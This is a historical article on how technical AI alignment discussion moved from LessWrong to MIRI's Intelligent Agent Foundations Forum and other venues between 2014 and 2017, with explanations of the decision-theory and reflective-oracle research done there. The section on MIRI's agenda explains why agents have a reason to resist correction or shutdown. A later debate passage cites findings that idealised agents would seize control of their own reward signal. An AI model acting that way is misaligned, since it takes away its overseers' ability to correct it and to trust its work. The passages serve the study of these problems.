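# Where technical AI alignment was discussed outside LessWrong, 2014 to 2017

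## Why was technical alignment writing looking for a new home in 2014?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Much of its early theory appeared on LessWrong, a group blog on rationality. Between 2014 and 2017, a large share of the technical and strategic writing about it moved to other sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, built the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) for mathematical work and also published on its own blog. The researcher Paul Christiano wrote on personal blogs. Arbital, a website for modular explanations and structured debate, hosted long articles by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. AI Impacts published evidence on when and how advanced AI will arrive. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) was an open place for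 people trying to do the most good with their resources to discuss alignment.

By 2014 LessWrong had been losing writers for some time. Some of its most technical discussion had moved to a private email group years earlier, and MIRI had meanwhile decided that it wanted mathematicians more than a large public audience.

### LessWrong and its technical minority

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a joint blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. In early 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from it to seed a new site, LessWrong, where readers could also publish and vote on each other's work. The site's stated purpose, quoted in the EA Forum's article on LessWrong, was "refining the art of human rationality", and AI was only one of many topics people wrote about there.

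*LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* reports that Google Analytics recorded 52.2 million pageviews over that period, or about 18,000 a day. The three most-viewed posts were, in order, "Don't Get Offended", "How to Be Happy" and "How to Beat Procrastination", and none of the top twenty deals with the mathematics of safe AI.

Technical work grew up there all the same. A good deal of it belonged to decision theory, the study of how an idealised agent should choose. By 2013 people in this corner of the site were working on three ideas that matter for what came later:

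- Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), tells an agent to take the action it would have committed to in advance, before it had observed anything.
- The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty about self-trust: an agent that demands proof before it acts cannot in general prove that a successor reasoning by the same rules is reliable, much as a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.
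- Program-based cooperation concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating, and the finding is that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they play only once.

### The private email group

Some of the people doing this work also talked on a closed mailing list called "decision-theory-workshop". In April 2010, Gary Drescher, who wrote a book on decision theory and ethics, sent the list a problem called "agent simulates predictor". Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* (2011), as a sample of the work done there.

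Drescher's problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers an agent two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other is closed, and holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. In the usual version the predictor is very good, so agents who take only the closed box end up rich. In Drescher's version the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor in full and learn what the closed box contains. It then treats the contents as something its choice cannot affect, and takes both boxes. The predictor has foreseen this with less computation and left the closed box empty, so the agent's extra computing power leaves it with only $1,000. Several LessWrong readers objected to the way the problem was posed. One thought it contradicted itself, because it seemed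 to assume that the predictor both does and does not predict correctly. Another called it underspecified, because Slepnev had not said what the predictor does when it can prove neither outcome.

The same trouble arises between two agents. Wei Dai's *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* reproduces a message to the list from January 2011 in which two updateless agents play a single prisoner's dilemma. Agent A has a limited number of computing steps and agent B has vastly more. While B works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A, discover A's move and then defect. In earlier versions of the theory, an agent chose only an output or a rule for producing outputs. Dai proposed letting it choose which program to turn itself into, and how long to think before doing so. A could then rewrite itself as a program that simulates the original pair and cooperates only if both have done the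 same within a time limit. B would then gain nothing by defecting, because A's new program would defect in return. Dai did not think the idea fully worked, and could not say precisely how to formulate it.

This was serious exploratory work, and almost nobody could read it. Dai later reposted the message on LessWrong because the list was private and its messages could not be linked to. Slepnev had seen the difficulty in 2011, and ended the post on Drescher's problem by asking whether LessWrong could produce the insights needed or whether the group should "keep working as a small clique". One commenter wanted the discussion moved to a dedicated section of LessWrong, because the email group could go weeks or a month between messages. The commenter thought that opening it up would lower the average standard but bring in more good contributions overall. Another reader, who had never commented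 and could not follow all the mathematics, said Slepnev's decision theory posts had kept them on the site.

LessWrong never got that section. When the IAFF opened to new contributors in March 2015, Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) described many of the forum's early users as people who had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory or had written relevant posts on LessWrong. The new forum therefore gave an existing group a public place to post.

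### MIRI turns to mathematics

Until early 2013 MIRI called itself the Singularity Institute, and it ran rationality training and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, alongside its research. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, posted that April, announced that MIRI now did only research. MIRI had spun the training out into a separate organisation and passed the conference to Singularity University. It would also put less effort into public outreach and give priority to mathematics. MIRI's *2013 in Review* traces the retreat from outreach to a provisional decision in mid-2012, when negotiations to sell the conference began.

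MIRI doubted that more publicity would achieve much, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were also doing more of it, with a prestige MIRI could not match. In its case for mathematics, MIRI divided the theory of "Friendly AI", its older name for AI with humane values, into mathematical problems that could already be stated clearly, such as the Löbian obstacle, and philosophical problems that could not yet be, such as how to extrapolate human values. It hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time, as Claude Shannon had done for the idea of information.

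There was also a practical reason to focus on technical problems. People must accept several disputed assumptions before they can take part in strategic research on AI risk, but a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that AI is dangerous. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had read and commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on the MIRI blog. This is a single anecdote, and one comment does not show that mathematics departments would start a research programme. MIRI chose to test the plan cheaply through workshops, rather than by hiring, until it knew better what produced results. Its first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants and the second had twelve, and it expected later ones to cost about $5,000 each.

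A year later, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) called for still less outreach and more investment in the technical agenda. This mattered a good deal for LessWrong, because MIRI no longer put much value on attracting a broad readership to its concerns, which the site had been good at.

### The technical agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out what MIRI wanted mathematicians to work on. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They say that building one requires finding out how to make an agent that pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers fix the mistakes they will certainly make. MIRI's page for the agenda uses "agent foundations" for the approach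 of developing the basic concepts first, using idealised models of reasoning, decision and self-modification, because little was known about how such systems would work.

In their report, Soares and Fallenstein argued for putting theory first by drawing a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described a perfect player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the ends. No computer can search a tree that size, but the description explains what practical chess programs are approximating, and so why anyone should trust their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence. They granted that in many fields working technology has come before the theory of it, but claimed that this order is too dangerous when errors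 can kill people. Whether one accepts that claim depends largely on whether one thinks idealised models will resemble the systems people eventually build.

They also selected problems by four criteria. A topic had to allow immediate progress, have few other researchers working on it, help with aligned systems in particular rather than AI in general, and be something that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. They considered program verification important but excluded it because a healthy research community was already studying it.

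Six areas remained. Work on realistic world-models treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about, whereas the standard mathematical account of learning, due to Ray Solomonoff, treats the agent as separate from the world and connected to it only by observations. A related problem is how to connect the agent's goals to its model of the world. If programmers ask for diamond and define it as an arrangement of atoms, the agent must still find the atoms in a model of physics that may not describe the world in those terms. Decision theory was on the list because the textbook versions lead to poor choices when other agents can predict what one will do, as in Newcomb's problem or in blackmail.

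Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already makes true or false but that nobody has yet proved or computed, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. Fallenstein told physicists in *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence* (2015) that ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the physical world well but assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical fact, which no real computer does. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an agent can rely on a more intelligent agent, including an improved version of itself. The Löbian obstacle arises here, and LaVictoire noted that one way around it creates a new fault, because the resulting agent can put off acting for ever.

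The other two areas, corrigibility and value learning, concern human error and human values. A corrigible AI system does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it, change it or shut it down. Corrigibility is hard to obtain because an agent is less likely to achieve its current goal if someone changes that goal, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist the change. Value learning covers methods by which a system could work out what people value, since people have never managed to write this down.

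### Fewer writers and a new audience

LessWrong's traffic declined from early 2012, and the charts in *The Decline of Discussion* (2014) show the number of posts dropping since 2011, though less clearly in the final year. Accounts of the site's decline usually date it from around 2013, when its best-known authors left. Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction, and Scott Alexander, another of the site's most popular writers, started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* attributes the departures partly to the growth of a community in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members could now just talk to each other, and partly to other projects. One commenter on the 2014 charts passed on a friend's advice to think of the site as an archive. By 2015, activity was a fraction of what it had been.

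The technical writers had never drawn much of LessWrong's traffic, so its decline alone probably did not push them out. They were also gaining readers from outside LessWrong. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, an academic book on the risks of AI. On 3–5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", where an open letter on research priorities circulated. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, MIRI concluded soon afterwards that funding for the field was about to increase, and began preparing to grow. LaVictoire's welcome post referred newcomers to the letter and Bostrom's book for the reasons behind the work.

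These newcomers had no reason to know LessWrong's habits. In a LessWrong announcement, *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), LaVictoire mentions academics who had followed a link to the decision theory posts and wondered why the same site discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter, but does not say who they were or when this happened. The Puerto Rico conference cannot have prompted MIRI to build the forum, which had already been running for two months. At most, it made the mismatch between LessWrong and its new readers more pressing.

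### The venues

Sources disagree about when the IAFF began. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* gives 4 November 2014, calculated from a copy of the first post that listed its age as 969 days. That post, Fallenstein's *Welcome!* (2014), states that anyone may read the forum but only invited members may write. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the forum to the public on 18 March 2015, which is presumably why the EA Forum's article on the Alignment Forum, the IAFF's successor, dates the IAFF's start to "around 2015".

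| Venue | Run by | Opened | Closed | Who could post | Who could comment | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Yudkowsky as founder; later MIRI, with the company Trike Apps | Beta on 26 February 2009 | Still open; relaunched in late 2017 | Registered users | Registered users | Rationality, philosophy, some decision theory and AI |
| Decision theory email group | Its members | By April 2010 | Date unknown | Members | Members | Unfinished ideas and test problems |
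| MIRI blog | MIRI | By 2013 | Open past 2017 | MIRI staff and guests | Readers, at least in 2013 | News, strategy, summaries of papers |
| Paul Christiano's blogs | Christiano | By 2014 | Open past 2017 | Christiano | Readers | Proposals for aligning AI systems, and objections to them |
| AI Impacts | Katja Grace and colleagues | 2014 | Open past 2017 | Project researchers | Readers | Evidence on the timing and course of AI progress |
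| EA Forum | Volunteers, later the Centre for Effective Altruism | September 2014 | Still open | Registered users | Registered users | Priorities, charities, careers, some AI strategy |
| IAFF | MIRI | 4 November 2014 for invited members; 18 March 2015 for the public | 2018 | Invited members; from March 2015 others could submit links | Invited members; from March 2015 others too, with limited visibility | Mathematical agent foundations research |
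| Arbital | A small start-up team working with Yudkowsky | 2015 | Development over by early 2018 | Registered users | Registered users | Explanations of mathematics and alignment |
| Alignment Forum | The LessWrong team | Beta on 10 July 2018; full launch on 29 October 2018 | Still open | Members | Members | Technical alignment research of all kinds |

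## Why did MIRI build a separate forum, and who could write on it?

Vladimir Slepnev, who had asked in 2011 whether the decision theorists should stay a small clique, first pushed for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF). Benja Fallenstein wrote the software with Elliott Jin and Alice Monday and opened the site to invited members in November 2014, before it had a name.

Fallenstein gave two reasons for building a separate forum. The first was that alignment research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong, though the site had hosted some discussion of the Löbian obstacle, updateless decision theory and corrigibility. A site devoted to research would make such discussions easier to find and to have. The second was that MIRI had a backlog of results it had not written up. The mathematics was not especially hard to write down, but a stand-alone report also had to explain why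 anyone would want the result, which was difficult. Readers who already knew MIRI's assumptions did not need this explanation. Fallenstein planned four such posts for the first two weeks, including one on AI systems that make predictions without an incentive to manipulate the people they predict.

### LessWrong's reputation

Patrick LaVictoire gave a third reason on 20 March 2015, when he announced the forum's public opening on LessWrong. He said that posts there on subjects like cryonics and Harry Potter had puzzled visiting academics. The announcement received 53 points and 43 comments, according to the count shown alongside *Forum Digest*, one of the summaries of forum research that LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor wrote that week.

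In December 2014, in *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, MIRI asked LessWrong's readers to comment on seven possible names for the forum. It wanted to avoid words like "friendly" and "normative", in case people concluded that MIRI thought of AI in human terms, hated technology or did moral philosophy. It particularly wanted to hear from people who could judge how a name would look on an academic CV. A postdoc in differential geometry replied that the word "engineering", used in one of the names, would put them off, and suspected it would put off many other pure mathematicians too. MIRI eventually chose the sixth name on its list.

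Commenters in the thread soon began discussing why LessWrong had a mixed reputation. Some thought outsiders saw a personality cult around Yudkowsky, or disliked the site's use of fan fiction to attract members. Others mentioned its jargon, its confidence in Bayesian probability and its association with Silicon Valley. One reader doubted that moving would help, since hostile critics could write the same things about the new site, point out its connection to LessWrong and treat the move as a victory.

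Most of this was LessWrong readers guessing what other people thought. The geometer's comment is better evidence because it came from the kind of person MIRI hoped to recruit, but it was about one word in a title, not LessWrong.

### How an outsider became a member

From March 2015 people without an invitation could work their way in:

1. Anyone could read the public part of the forum without an account.
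2. To contribute, a newcomer logged in through Facebook, which reduced spam.
3. The newcomer could then submit a titled link to something published elsewhere, such as a post on a personal blog. At this stage only the newcomer and the members could see it. Newcomers' comments began hidden in the same way.
4. When one member had clicked "Like" on the contribution, members could reply to it.
5. A second member's Like made the contribution visible to everyone.
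6. Newcomers who had submitted a few links to good work of their own received an invitation from the administrators. They could then write posts and comments on the forum itself, and Like what others submitted.

The last step gave each new member a say in which outsiders' writing the public would see. MIRI also hoped to let members recommend people for membership, and expected to change the details as the forum grew.

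LessWrong readers pointed out practical problems at once. One, writing from Oxford, said that many productive people there had chosen not to have Facebook accounts, and named "Nick and Anders", presumably Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. If so, Bostrom could not join in the usual way, even though LaVictoire's welcome post recommended his book to newcomers. The forum's developers agreed that a Google login was a high priority but were short of time. Another reader had submitted a link that received the two Likes it needed to become public, but their replies in the discussion below it stayed hidden. This reader thought that requiring two Likes for every comment might discourage new people too much.

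### What the forum took from MathOverflow

The tiers came from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. In the December thread, a commenter had suggested that MIRI talk to David Zureick-Brown, one of MathOverflow's founders, who was already interested in MIRI's work. By March the forum's organisers had taken advice from him and another founder, Anton Geraschenko. The organisers described their ideal as "a transparent box where high-quality conversation happens", with a way of carefully letting new contributors in.

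They also wanted MathOverflow's narrow focus and firm moderation. The Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons* (2011) attributes much of the site's success to a clear mandate that questions be specific, answerable and at research level, but not so hard that each would need its own research programme. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) reports that MathOverflow had 23,000 users and 40,000 conversations after three years. It describes the moderation as "fairly tight" and notes that some users complained about it.

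The two sites used tiers for different purposes, however. MathOverflow let newcomers ask and answer questions from the start. Votes from other users earned them reputation points, which brought new privileges, as Stack Overflow's *Membership has its privileges* (2010) explains for the network whose system MathOverflow used. Most of the higher privileges listed by Meta Stack Exchange are powers over other people's writing, such as editing posts without review, seeing deleted posts and voting to delete. On IAFF, a newcomer could not post publicly until two members approved. The administrators decided who became a member, and no score brought membership automatically.

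In December, a LessWrong reader wrote that if MIRI meant to depart from the most successful mathematics forum on the internet, it should know exactly why. MIRI answered that several people had already mentioned MathOverflow and that its own forum had a different purpose "in a number of ways", but did not say what they were.

Agent foundations research was poorly suited to a site like MathOverflow, which explains the separate forum better than the reason MIRI gave. Martin and Pease (2013), in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, analysed a sample of MathOverflow's questions and found that users had answered 90% of them completely or in part. They concluded that the site worked by sharing information that somebody already knew and other users could readily check. Agent foundations had no large body of settled results to look up, and much of the work was finding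 the right definitions. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* reports little work of that kind on MathOverflow, where most questions extended or refined existing theory.

This is a good reason for IAFF to publish essays and research notes instead of questions and answers, but a weaker reason to hide newcomers' contributions, since MathOverflow kept its standard high without doing so. A small forum might still have more need to hide them, because it has fewer people to correct or vote down a bad post.

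### A section of LessWrong instead

In December, another commenter asked why MIRI could not add a "Technical Discussion" section to LessWrong, alongside the Main and Discussion sections. The commenter worried that LessWrong was giving up yet another of its reasons to exist. Nearly the same proposal had come up in 2011, when Slepnev wrote about the private email group.

Other readers defended the separate site for reasons beyond reputation. One suggested that people who keep work and play apart would not know whether LessWrong was work or play. Another thought a fresh start was better because LessWrong's moderators had been slow to respond to complaints of mass downvoting. A reader who disagreed pointed out that plenty of technical discussion had already taken place on LessWrong, and that most contributors were unpaid and so were writing in their free time anyway.

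A dedicated section of LessWrong could have addressed both of Fallenstein's reasons, since alignment research would have been on topic there and regular readers would have known the background. With some work on the software, MIRI could presumably have restricted who posted there too. But a visiting academic would still have been one click from the rest of LessWrong. The case for a separate site therefore depended heavily on reputation, for which there was little evidence.

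MIRI did not intend its staff to abandon LessWrong. In March an effective altruism supporter with friends considering donations asked where to put non-technical questions now, and whether everyone at MIRI had left for the new forum. The supporter was told that LessWrong remained a great place for subjects the new forum excluded.

### What members could write about

The forum's core subjects were the six areas of MIRI's technical agenda, including decision theory and value learning. *Welcome, new contributors!* adds groundwork for self-modifying agents, abstract properties of goal systems, workable theoretical or computational models of any of these topics, and anything else directly connected to MIRI's research mission.

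The same post lists subjects that moderators might close down, including general mathematical logic, general philosophy of mind, futurism, existential risks, effective altruism and human rationality. Two further exclusions, on AI research and on informal argument, caused most of the trouble in March, and LaVictoire rewrote both in the discussion.

| Point at issue | Wording at launch | Wording after the objections |
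|---|---|---|
| AI research | "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning" are off topic | "general advances" in the same fields are off topic |
| Informal argument | Anything that "cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically" is off topic | "Non-technical philosophizing" is off topic |
| Exceptions | None | Any excluded subject is allowed if "directly applied to a more relevant area" |

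The objection to the rule on informal argument was that it would exclude people still working out how to formalise something, for instance by looking for a principle in examples, and that it might encourage "cargo cult formalization", papers that look like mathematics but lack its substance. This was a fair criticism on MIRI's own terms, since its strategy was to turn philosophical problems into mathematical ones, which requires discussing them informally first. LaVictoire replied that the rule was meant to encourage partly formalised work while keeping out purely non-technical philosophy, and asked for better wording.

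Commenters had argued the same point at greater length in December. One thought that putting numbers on an idea that does not work conceptually was wasted effort, and that MIRI should first get the philosophy as firm as possible. MIRI's representative, who was trained in philosophy, answered that writing an intuition down precisely is a good way to find out whether it is coherent. The representative's example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and learns by considering every computable account of its observations. Hutter had turned philosophical ideas into mathematics, and Yudkowsky's objections to AIXI had then raised informal questions again, such as whether an agent can be truly intelligent if it cannot reason about itself. The representative thought that progress involves moving both from philosophy to mathematics and back, and that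 in 2014 the field lacked mathematics more than philosophy.

MathOverflow offers some support for the looser rule, because people could take part without being rigorous even though the site is for professional mathematicians. Martin and Pease found that a typical response there was an informal dialogue that allowed for error and speculation, and that participants acknowledged a mistake in 37% of the discussions they sampled.

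### The quarrel over machine learning

The exclusion of recent AI research provoked the angriest response. One reader told the organisers to enjoy their "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and declined to take part. Another commenter thought the wording would put off AI researchers who were already sympathetic to safety. The first person to reply said that the forum was for groundwork that would hold up against smarter-than-human AI, and that people could discuss the latest techniques in plenty of other places. The critic answered that there was nowhere else to discuss practical work on AI safety.

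The critic mainly argued that theory and practice advance together. The critic supposed that recommendation systems at Google and Facebook were already showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Building a recommendation system whose output respected its creators' values, the critic argued, would help people immediately and would probably teach researchers more about the larger problem than studying an ungrounded theoretical question. The critic also thought time spent on AIXI was probably wasted, because real systems would combine many special-purpose techniques and look nothing like it. A commenter in December had imagined a developer with a dangerous AI asking MIRI for safety features and being told that MIRI had nothing compatible because the system was finite.

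A commenter who worked for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI gave the fullest defence, arguing that designing a safe agent with unlimited computing power should be easier than designing one without, so a field that cannot do the first will struggle to say much about the second. The commenter added that researchers can state what a component must achieve, such as a given accuracy in prediction, without specifying the algorithm. Another commenter cited 2011 results by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who used idealised agents like AIXI to show that several kinds of advanced agent would seize control of their own reward signal instead of doing the task meant to earn it.

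The two sides also disagreed about the history of computing. The defender said that Alan Turing had worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The critic replied that Charles Babbage had designed such a machine nearly a century before Turing, and another reader added that Konrad Zuse built a working one for practical purposes, perhaps without knowing of Turing's work.

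The defender read the rules generously. A post arguing that deep learning can or cannot learn human values would be on topic, as would a small-scale demonstration of value learning like the critic's recommendation system, but a report on how well deep learning performed on standard tasks would not. This reading allowed much of what the critic wanted, although a machine learning researcher who saw only the launch wording could not have known that.

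They still disagreed about how much time there was. The critic expected AI with general, human-like abilities in 10 to 15 years, and argued that a programme of pure theory is useless until it is nearly complete. The defender thought that date fairly unlikely and agreed that partial solutions would be worth having by then, but did not know a good way to produce them. A third commenter put the median date close to 2070. By 2026, machine learning had produced systems that made the critic's forecast look much better than the 2070 estimate, and those systems drew little on AIXI.

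## What research was worked out on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum?

MIRI's researchers and collaborators published 139 posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) in 2015, according to MIRI's review of that year (MIRI, 2016). Some of the research in these posts began on the forum. Other results came from MIRI's workshops or its office, and members used the forum to correct them or look for applications.

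Newcomers in March 2015 had several months of private discussion to catch up on. In launch week, three members recapped it in short digests with links, one for each topic. In her *Forum Digest* on reflective oracles, Jessica Taylor wrote that the papers were enough for readers who only wanted the current state of the research, and that the posts showed how it had developed.

### Reflective oracles

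AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers can contain another AIXI. Fallenstein thought the problem was not limited to AIXI. Decision theory's ideal reasoner is supposed to know everything that happens in each world it thinks possible, which leads to a paradox if one of those worlds contains another reasoner of the same kind.

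Two programs cannot always predict each other, even if each has unlimited computing time and the other's code. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each runs the other to find out what it will choose, neither ever finishes. A better method of prediction would not help, because whatever the two programs chose, one of them would have foreseen a loss and chosen differently.

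Game theory avoids the paradox by letting players randomise. If both play heads half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But game theory treats players as separate from the rest of the world, and Fallenstein wanted agents that were an ordinary part of it.

Fallenstein posted a first solution, *Topological truth predicates*, on 15 November 2014, eleven days after the forum opened to members. It used the language of set theory to describe a function that takes two statements that cannot both be true. The function returns 0 if the first is true and 1 if the second is true. If neither is true, it may return any number from 0 to 1, which serves as the probability of a random answer. Checking the details required a good knowledge of set theory and topology.

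Paul Christiano replied that the model in Fallenstein's post was nice but that few people would be able to follow it in this form. He suggested replacing the logical statements with programs that can toss coins. He had discussed such a version with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013, and had worked it out with Taylor that April after a MIRI workshop. He only vaguely remembered this when he saw Fallenstein's post a year and a half later, and found the details by searching his old email. Fallenstein adopted the suggestion in a follow-up post.

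Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, gave the definition that later work builds on. An oracle O is a device that a program can consult. It takes a program M and a fraction p, and returns 1 or 0 in answer to the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may itself consult O. For programs that are certain to halt, the oracle is reflective if it obeys three rules:

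- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O returns 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O returns 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, O may return either answer, at random and in any proportion.

The third rule prevents paradox. For example, a program M could ask the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite, outputting 0 if the oracle returns 1 and 1 if the oracle returns 0. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

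1. Suppose q is less than 1/2. Then M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the first rule requires the oracle to return 1 every time. That makes q equal to 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose q is greater than 1/2. Then M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the second rule requires the oracle to return 0 every time. That makes q equal to 0, another contradiction.
3. Only q = 1/2 is left. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

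The paper also proves that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. The proof uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which mathematicians also use to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

An agent with such an oracle can choose well without simulating anyone. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and rates outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the values of the outcomes that actions 1 and 0 would lead to. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better on average. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. If action 0 earns $20, which the agent values at 1, and action 1 earns $15, which it values at 0.75, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle returns 0, and the agent takes the $20.

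When several agents of this kind play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, using randomness from the oracle. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time. Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, asked on the forum what happens in games with several equilibria, and whether these agents would betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein answered that the oracle determines which equilibrium they play, and that they would betray each other, though this was not meant as a recommendation. The oracles therefore did not help achieve the cooperation between programs that had interested decision theorists for years. Taylor posted a first attempt at combining the oracles with updateless decision theory, but described it as unsatisfactory because an agent acted as if its decision determined only what its exact copies did.

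The forum contributed more to the next step, a version of Solomonoff's theory of learning that could predict a world containing the predictor. In Fallenstein's first version, the oracle returned 0 for any program that might run for ever, which made the definition complicated. In a later post, the oracle could give partly arbitrary answers about such programs, which removed most of the complications. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor published the result in 2015, together with a version of AIXI that treats itself as part of its environment.

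### The grain of truth

Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, saw that the oracles applied to an older problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each learns by Bayesian updating and initially gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do. It is hard to find a set of strategies that the players can have beliefs about and that also contains the best responses to those beliefs.

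It is easy to find a small set of strategies that contains the best response to uncertainty about which of them an opponent is using. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent betrays it, and then betrays forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property, because the best response is then outside the set. A Bayesian reasoner usually has to be more powerful than anything it reasons about, and several theorems show that combinations of attractive properties are impossible.

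Leike and his co-authors used the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. This set contains every computable strategy. It also contains the best responses, because a program with the oracle can average over all the other strategies and then compare actions by the method above. The paper also shows that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled.

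Bayesian players reach equilibrium if they know what game they are playing, but may not if they also have to learn the game. In one of the paper's examples, two players are playing Matching Pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could easily do better, but it never changes its routine because it starts out nearly certain that any change would mean no reward ever again. Players do converge to equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the player explore enough to discover its mistakes.

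The paper grew out of a 2014 forum post and appeared at a leading academic venue, the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Theorists are still developing this line of work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) spells out definitions and algorithms that the 2016 paper left implicit, and its announcement, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, describes an application to agents that predict their own actions. The work remains a theory of idealised agents, and the 2025 paper calls the assumption that all players use the same oracle hard to justify.

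### Proof-based decision theory

Agents with reflective oracles work out what their actions cause. Updateless decision theory was meant for problems such as Newcomb's problem, in which knowing what an action causes is not enough. One way to make the theory precise is to have the agent search for proofs of statements like "if I take this action, I get this much" and take the action with the best proven payoff. Such an agent can treat a prediction of its choice like any other fact that follows from its code.

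A very simple choice shows the weakness of this method. An agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note from a table. Suppose its program looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic (Peano arithmetic, or PA), of this statement S: "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect S to be false and the search to fail. But in logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q happens to be. The argument then goes like this:

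1. If PA proves S, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. If the agent takes the $5, both halves of S are true. It does get $5, and the half about the $10 is true because the agent does not take the $10.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if S is provable then S is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves this about a statement, it also proves the statement itself. So PA proves S, and the agent takes the $5.

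Every step is valid, and S is true. The agent loses $5 by acting on a true statement about an action it never takes. Forum members called such statements spurious counterfactuals.

An agent can avoid this particular trap by looking for proofs of the highest payoffs first, because it would quickly prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Another remedy on the forum was called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof can exist as long as the axioms are sound. The agent can therefore no longer dismiss an option by proving that it will not choose it.

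Slepnev opened this line of work with *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, one of the posts MIRI listed when it publicly announced the forum. He credited the ideas to Yudkowsky, Dai, Vladimir Nesov and himself, and claimed only the mathematical model as new. The model uses provability logic, a small formal language with a symbol for "it is provable that". In a reply, Fallenstein said the post was more than an introduction to old ideas, because it put updateless agents and the cooperating programs of earlier work into one framework. The model also made such agents easy to study, since an ordinary computer can quickly work out what an agent written in this language does, even though the agent searches through infinitely many proofs. Fallenstein wrote a short program to do this.

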